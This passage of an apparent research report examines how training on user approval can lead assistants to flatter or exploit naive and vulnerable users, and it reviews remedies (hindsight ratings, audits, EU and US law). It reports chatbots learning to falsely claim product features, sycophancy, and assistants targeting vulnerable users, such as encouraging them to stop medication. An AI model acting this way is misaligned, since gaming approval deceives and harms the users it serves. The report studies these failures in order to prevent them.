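| Honest answer for everyone | 40% | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
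| Exploitative answer for everyone | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70.4% |
| Exploitative answer two-thirds of the time, for everyone | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Exploitative answer for naive users only | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80.2% |

Without a cue, training on the average favours honesty with everyone. Training on the lowest group's score favours giving everyone the exploitative answer two-thirds of the time, because honesty leaves naive users the least satisfied. The result would be the same if only one user in a million were naive, because the share of naive users no longer matters. With a cue, both objectives favour targeting. Sorting users by their choices could make naive users easier to target, because it pools their ratings and fits a reward model to what they like.

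This failure follows from the model used in this report. Chakraborty and colleagues don't study people who misjudge what is good for them, and neither does most work on related methods. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives bounds on each group's welfare, but it assumes that people's choices reflect their welfare, apart from random variation. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that maximising the average benefit of feedback can leave a subgroup's minimum needs unmet even when the budget could cover every group's, and that suitable weights can correct this. But if benefit is measured by naive users' approval, giving those users extra weight makes matters worse. Counting each of their ratings ten times has the same effect as having them rate ten times as often, so exploiting everyone would raise the weighted average.

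*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) traces such problems to RLHF's assumption that human raters give a coherent and morally correct signal. A worst-group objective could protect naive users if the developer scored each group by how well its members fared. Exploitation would then lower the naive group's score, and training would favor changes that raised it.

### Ratings given after the consequences

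Ratings come closer to welfare when raters know what followed an answer. Waiting for real consequences is slow and can expose people to harm, so *RLHS* simulates them. A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and what would result, and the rater then judges the assistant. The simulation can determine the facts without relying on what the assistant said, which prevents the assistant from earning a higher rating by making the outcome look better than it would be.

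The researchers tested this on chatbots that helped people choose products, restaurants or courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer couldn't. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the value customers got, because the chatbot learned to say that televisions had features they lacked. When trained on ratings given in hindsight, it learned to say that none of the televisions met the customer's requirement.

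A language model supplied the feedback for training, but 200 people then tried out the two resulting chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

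The value was −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, zero if they bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

The benefit carried over weakly to sycophancy in other settings. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. It scored 0.667 after training with hindsight and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

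In the model, hindsight lowers g. If enough naive users withdraw their approval once they see the consequences, g becomes negative, and exploitation no longer increases reward even with a perfect cue. With the earlier figures, more than 56 percent of the naive users who first approved of the exploitative answer would have to change their minds for its approval to fall below the honest answer's.

Harm that affects only some people may produce less regret. Imagine that 30 percent of those who stop their medication relapse, and only they withdraw their approval. The exploitative answer's approval among naive users falls from 90 to 63 percent, which is still above the honest answer's 40 percent. So g falls from 0.5 to 0.23, and the threshold rises from 17 to 30 percent. The cue that picked out a group in which 29 percent of users were naive would no longer be accurate enough for exploitation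 to raise average approval, but a perfect cue would be. A developer could make the risk clearer by simulating many outcomes for each answer and showing raters how many ended in relapse.

The shoppers could also see immediately whether the television met the requirement. A person whose partner leaves after a confrontation may never learn whether the assistant's advice contributed. Many Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still held them afterwards. A simulation would have to predict such outcomes correctly, and the rater would have to be persuaded that the advice caused them.

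*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards users' goals, and judging whole series of conversations instead of single replies. With real users, this means linking later conversations to earlier ones, which gives users somewhat less privacy.

### Raters who didn't write the prompt

Developers can also have answers rated by people who didn't write the prompts. This would lower g if people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. A cue in the prompt would also reveal less about the rater.

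But strangers don't know whom an answer could hurt. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, without giving any details about the user. A separate language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with particular circumstances, described in profiles written by health and finance professionals. The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but only about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

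Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the user to each question. They tried the facts people said they would be most likely to mention and the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety, but neither set closed the gap. The study was exploratory and didn't check the ratings against a large sample of human judgements, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

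Raters therefore need to see the user's circumstances, even if that means showing them private information. Safety scores used in training need to be based on the same information.

### Limits on how answers may vary

A developer could also limit how far answers vary with signs of vulnerability. In the earlier example, an assistant trained at β = 100 encouraged 94 percent of the people who showed a cue and almost nobody else. A rule that kept the rates for people with and without a cue within five percentage points of each other would cut the first rate from 94 percent to about 5 percent.

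The rule restores the protection that sophisticated users give naive ones when everyone gets the same answer. It doesn't help with subjects such as quarrels, where so many users may be naive that flattering everyone raises average approval. The developer also has to guess which signs to check.

A strict limit would also rule out useful differences, such as a stronger warning for someone who has relapsed before. The developer could instead set a minimum, such as requiring every answer about stopping medication to mention the risk of relapse, and let the assistant add more when the user's history warrants it. A minimum limits what an exploitative answer can leave out and doesn't hide useful information from the assistant.

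### Audits for vulnerable users

An audit can test vulnerable users separately, so that good results for everyone else don't hide harm to them.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) carried out such an audit in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or fear of abandonment, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

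Concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least severe with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It increased as conversations went on. Scores for concerning behaviour were significantly lower with healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things, so a test with only healthy users would have underestimated the problem. Risk was highest when normally helpful support, such as validation, reinforced the user's particular condition.

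Chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score, while GPT-5 came second with 3.02. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of Claude models to play the users and score the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the scoring model agreed with individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another, although both correlations were below 0.5.

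This audit measures harm to vulnerable users but doesn't show that a chatbot targets them. The healthy users' messages differed from the vulnerable users' messages in more than one cue, and a reply that is harmless to one person can be dangerous to another. The model playing the user was also meant to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often real conversations go wrong.

An audit doesn't change the reward by itself, so it protects users only if the developer delays a release or retrains the assistant when one group does badly, even if the average looks good.

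### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

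They remained in place in December 2026. Parliament approved a simplification of the Act in June 2026 that kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) reports that a further ban, on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, took effect on 2 December.

Neither of the two earlier bans requires intent. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that both cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban on manipulation the same way. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe almost exactly the problem with approval training. They explain that a system may learn manipulative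 techniques, whatever its provider intends, because these can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and they don't treat a system as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps against likely harm. Holla's *The AI Act explained* adds that a provider who knows about such effects and does nothing may still be exploiting people. Testing for harm to vulnerable users and acting on the results would help a company show that it had taken appropriate steps.

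An assistant that learned to encourage naive users to stop their medication could therefore fall under the ban on manipulation. An authority would have to show that the advice seriously impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A relapse would probably count as significant harm, but an afternoon wasted on a bad short story wouldn't.

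The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is narrower. The Commission's guidelines exclude any group not defined by age, disability or social or economic situation. Long-term depression might count as a disability, but wanting validation after a quarrel doesn't. The Commission also recommends interpreting both bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

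#### Average and vulnerable consumers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which applies alongside the AI Act, forbids practices likely to make consumers take commercial decisions they otherwise wouldn't. Authorities usually judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This person resembles a sophisticated user, so a practice that misleads only a naive 2 percent of users could pass the test. The EU's Court of Justice softened the test slightly in 2024, when it accepted in the Compass Banca case that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

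Article 5(3) of the directive sets a different test for practices that are likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee this. Authorities then judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. Credulity is close to what economists call naivety, so this test fits the problem better. But a developer may not foresee harm to users whom the assistant picks out by an obscure cue, and those users may not form a clearly identifiable group. The directive also concerns commercial decisions, such as renewing a subscription, so it probably doesn't cover a decision to stop medication.

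The AI Act's ban on manipulation takes more account of individual users. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities start from the average member of the targeted group, but can consider a specific person when manipulation is so personalised that an average is of little use.

#### State laws on companion chatbots

Two early American laws regulate companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

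These duties apply even to chatbot behaviour that training produced unintentionally. But they cover only a few dangers. A companion chatbot could follow the required procedure on suicide, identify itself as an AI every few hours and still flatter a lonely user into ending a friendship.

Laws can make the amount of harm to users matter to a company, which approval training doesn't do. Expected fines and damages rise with the harm, so managers have a reason to care about it. The company still has to find the harm and change the training reward to account for it.

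### Who gains and who loses when naive customers are protected

In a market with a cross-subsidy, protecting naive customers costs sophisticated ones money. In the earlier example of a hidden add-on, half the buyers are naive, sellers can charge up to 20 for the add-on, and avoiding it costs 5. The table shows what happens if a regulator lowers that maximum price, with all amounts relative to the cost of supply.

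| Maximum add-on price | Base price | Naive buyer's total | Sophisticated buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | +10 | −5 |
| 12 | −6 | +6 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

With a maximum add-on price of 12, naive buyers gain as much as sophisticated buyers lose. With a maximum of 4, sophisticated buyers buy the add-on because that is cheaper than avoiding it. Naive buyers then gain 10 and sophisticated buyers lose only 5, because nobody wastes money on avoidance any more.

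In the United States, the CARD Act of 2009 capped penalty fees on credit cards and required lenders to explain their terms more clearly. *Naïve Consumers and Financial Mistakes* (Exler and Hansak, 2025) studies both measures in a detailed model of American credit cards. In the model, naive borrowers underestimate how often they will pay late or exceed their limit, so they choose cards with low interest and high penalty fees. Both measures reduce lenders' income from fees, and lenders raise interest rates to make up for it. Naive borrowers end up better off, while sophisticated borrowers, who rarely paid the fees, end up worse off.

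The studies of real accounts that Exler and Hansak cite have more mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the Act reduced the overall cost of borrowing. Nelson found that prices fell on average but rose in parts of the market. Dou and colleagues found that riskier borrowers lost more of their share of available credit than other borrowers did. These studies compare borrowers by risk or price rather than naivety, so the conclusion that sophisticated borrowers lose comes mainly from the model. Britain's overdraft reform had a smaller effect on better-off customers than a full cross-subsidy would imply.

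Protecting naive users of an assistant should meet less resistance, because their approval does not subsidize sophisticated users. Sophisticated users could still lose if revenue from flattery had paid for free use, or if a crude remedy made the assistant contradict people who were right or ignore useful facts about them.

Exler and Hansak also find that a modest cap on debt payments relative to income can help naive borrowers, but a tight one can push them towards worse contracts. They choose cards with even higher penalty fees because the lower interest on those cards keeps them under the cap. A regulator who watched only interest payments would think that the cap was working. A developer who penalised open agreement and measured nothing else could make the same mistake while the assistant learned to reassure naive users by leaving out the risks.
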